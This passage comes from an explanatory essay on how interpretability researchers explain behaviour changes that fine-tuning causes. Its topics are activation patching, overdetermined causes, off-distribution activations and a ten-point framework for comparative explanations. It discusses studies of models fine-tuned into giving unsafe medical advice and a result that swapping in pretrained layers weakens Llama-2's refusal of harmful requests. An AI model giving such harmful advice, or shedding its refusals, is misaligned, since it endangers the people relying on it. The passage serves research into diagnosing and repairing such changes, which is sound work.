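The bad-advice model's replies moved from clearly unsafe towards appropriate. This may give developers a way to repair the model, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than patching, because the classifier could have used any difference between the responses, including their style, and the researchers chose the strength of 15 themselves.

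### When several differences would each be enough

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard philosophical example to show how causal tests can miss causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If we take away only one rock, the bottle still breaks, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither mattered.

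Fine-tuning could overdetermine a reply in the same way. Suppose it makes two internal changes. What a patch reveals depends on how they combine, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains with OR and AND gates:

| Test | Either change is enough (OR) | Both are necessary (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one change from the fine-tuned model | Still "wait" | "Call" |
| Add one change to the original model | "Wait" | Still "call" |

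Removing changes one at a time misses both causes in the OR case, and adding them one at a time misses both in the AND case. Mueller therefore recommends testing both removals and additions.

With whole-layer patches, the order of the layers matters too. Suppose fine-tuning changed layers 5 and 20, and either change alone would make the model say "wait". Copying the original model's activations into layer 10 of the fine-tuned model undoes only the layer-5 change, so the model still says "wait". The reply changes only when the patch reaches layer 20, so a researcher might conclude that layer 20 alone was responsible. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-5 activations into the original would reveal the earlier cause.

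Sharma and Trivedi's misaligned models look more like the AND case, since patching removed the misalignment much more easily than it introduced it. Another of their results looks more like redundancy. Llama-2-7B-chat kept its trained refusal of harmful requests when they replaced any block of up to four neighbouring layers with the pretrained model's, but replacing some blocks of eight weakened it greatly. This need not be overdetermination, because each layer might contribute a little to refusal, with the behaviour disappearing only when enough of those contributions are removed.

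Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. There was already evidence for a related problem, in which one component takes over when another is removed. Often, though, several causes add up, and researchers can then measure each one's effect.

Retraining can miss causes too. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on two collections of bad advice, either of which would make it say "wait". Retraining without one collection wouldn't change the answer, so the difference-closure test that Lavelle and colleagues propose would rule out each collection as a cause. A control trained without either would show that the collections together matter, and two more models, each trained on one collection, would show that either is enough.

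### A patched model is unlike either original

The later layers of a patched model receive activations that they never received in training, which in extreme cases can make the model produce gibberish. Ciaperoni and colleagues first selected layer 15 of Qwen3-4B, but moved to layer 13 because several patched replies were degenerate. This was reasonable, but it means that their choice of layer depended partly on the effects of patching.

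Fluent replies can mislead as well. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Copying a whole activation avoids this problem, but the activation may still be unusual for the model that receives it. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses but that happens to produce the expected answer.

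Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from normal ones helped little, and on one task it did worse than chance. The results from unaltered models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately excluded the part of the activation that normally carries the answer. They patched between prompts within one model, so the rate could differ for patches between models.

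Zhou also used five pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models to test how far later layers depend on earlier ones. Swapping in the tuned model's later layers raised its preferred token by 2.44 logits on average after its own earlier layers, but by only 0.76 after the pretrained model's. A patch can therefore restore the old behaviour partly because the later layers no longer get the input they depend on. OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for maths, didn't show this dependence on maths prompts. Its later layers added 3.43 logits after the pretrained model's earlier layers and 3.28 after its own.

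### Ten requirements for explaining a change

In an earlier version of their paper, Ciaperoni and colleagues explained each model separately and then compared the two explanations. The later version makes the change itself the thing to explain, and its definition includes the intervention that produced it:

comparative explanation = Φ(reference model, updated model, intervention)

Φ is whatever method produces the explanation. Comparing two separate explanations is still the simplest method, but the researchers now argue that it can make ordinary drift look like a cause. They had originally used 15 prompts and only suggested a reverse patch, so in the later version of the experiment they ran that patch and added the urgent-care metric and the placebo.

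They set ten requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and measures for both models |
| Localization | Where in the model the relevant change is |
| Contrastive relevance | A difference that accompanies the change in behaviour |
| Robustness | The same explanation across paraphrases and seeds |
| Specificity | Evidence that this intervention, not training in general, was responsible |
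| Causal verifiability | A test that the difference caused the change |
| Operability | A way to reverse the change without disturbing other behaviour |
| Onset localization | When the mechanism first appeared |
| Traceability | Links to the data, settings and checkpoints |
| Clarity | Plain wording that separates causes from correlations |

Contrastive relevance and causal verifiability together come close to Lipton's difference condition, since the first requires a difference and the second a cause. Specificity applies the condition again with a control fine-tune as the reference model. Aligned measurement and robustness help establish that the difference is real. The other five criteria go beyond the condition. An explanation can be correct without covering when the mechanism appeared or how to reverse it, though a developer would want to know both.

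None of the ten determines which foil to use. The definition takes the version just before the change as the reference model. Specificity also requires a control but doesn't specify which one, and both correct medical advice and creative writing qualify. The foil behaviour depends on the metric. A reply that tells the patient to wait and one that declines to give medical advice both count as failing to recommend urgent care, so we can't use this metric to explain why the model gave one rather than the other.

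Ciaperoni and colleagues also argue that a new kind of explanation is necessary because tools for explaining a single model can't show what changed. They are answering the objection that such tools are enough, perhaps including the model's own account of its reasons. They add that this account may be fluent without describing the model's actual computation.

Another objection is that developers need only test behaviour. The researchers reply that tests reveal a change after it has happened but give little help in predicting or repairing the next one. Their experiment supports only part of this reply, because they used steering to identify a possible repair but didn't use the internal analysis to predict a new change. Their best evidence that the bad advice was responsible, the 25.8-point gap between the two fine-tuned models, came from testing behaviour alone.
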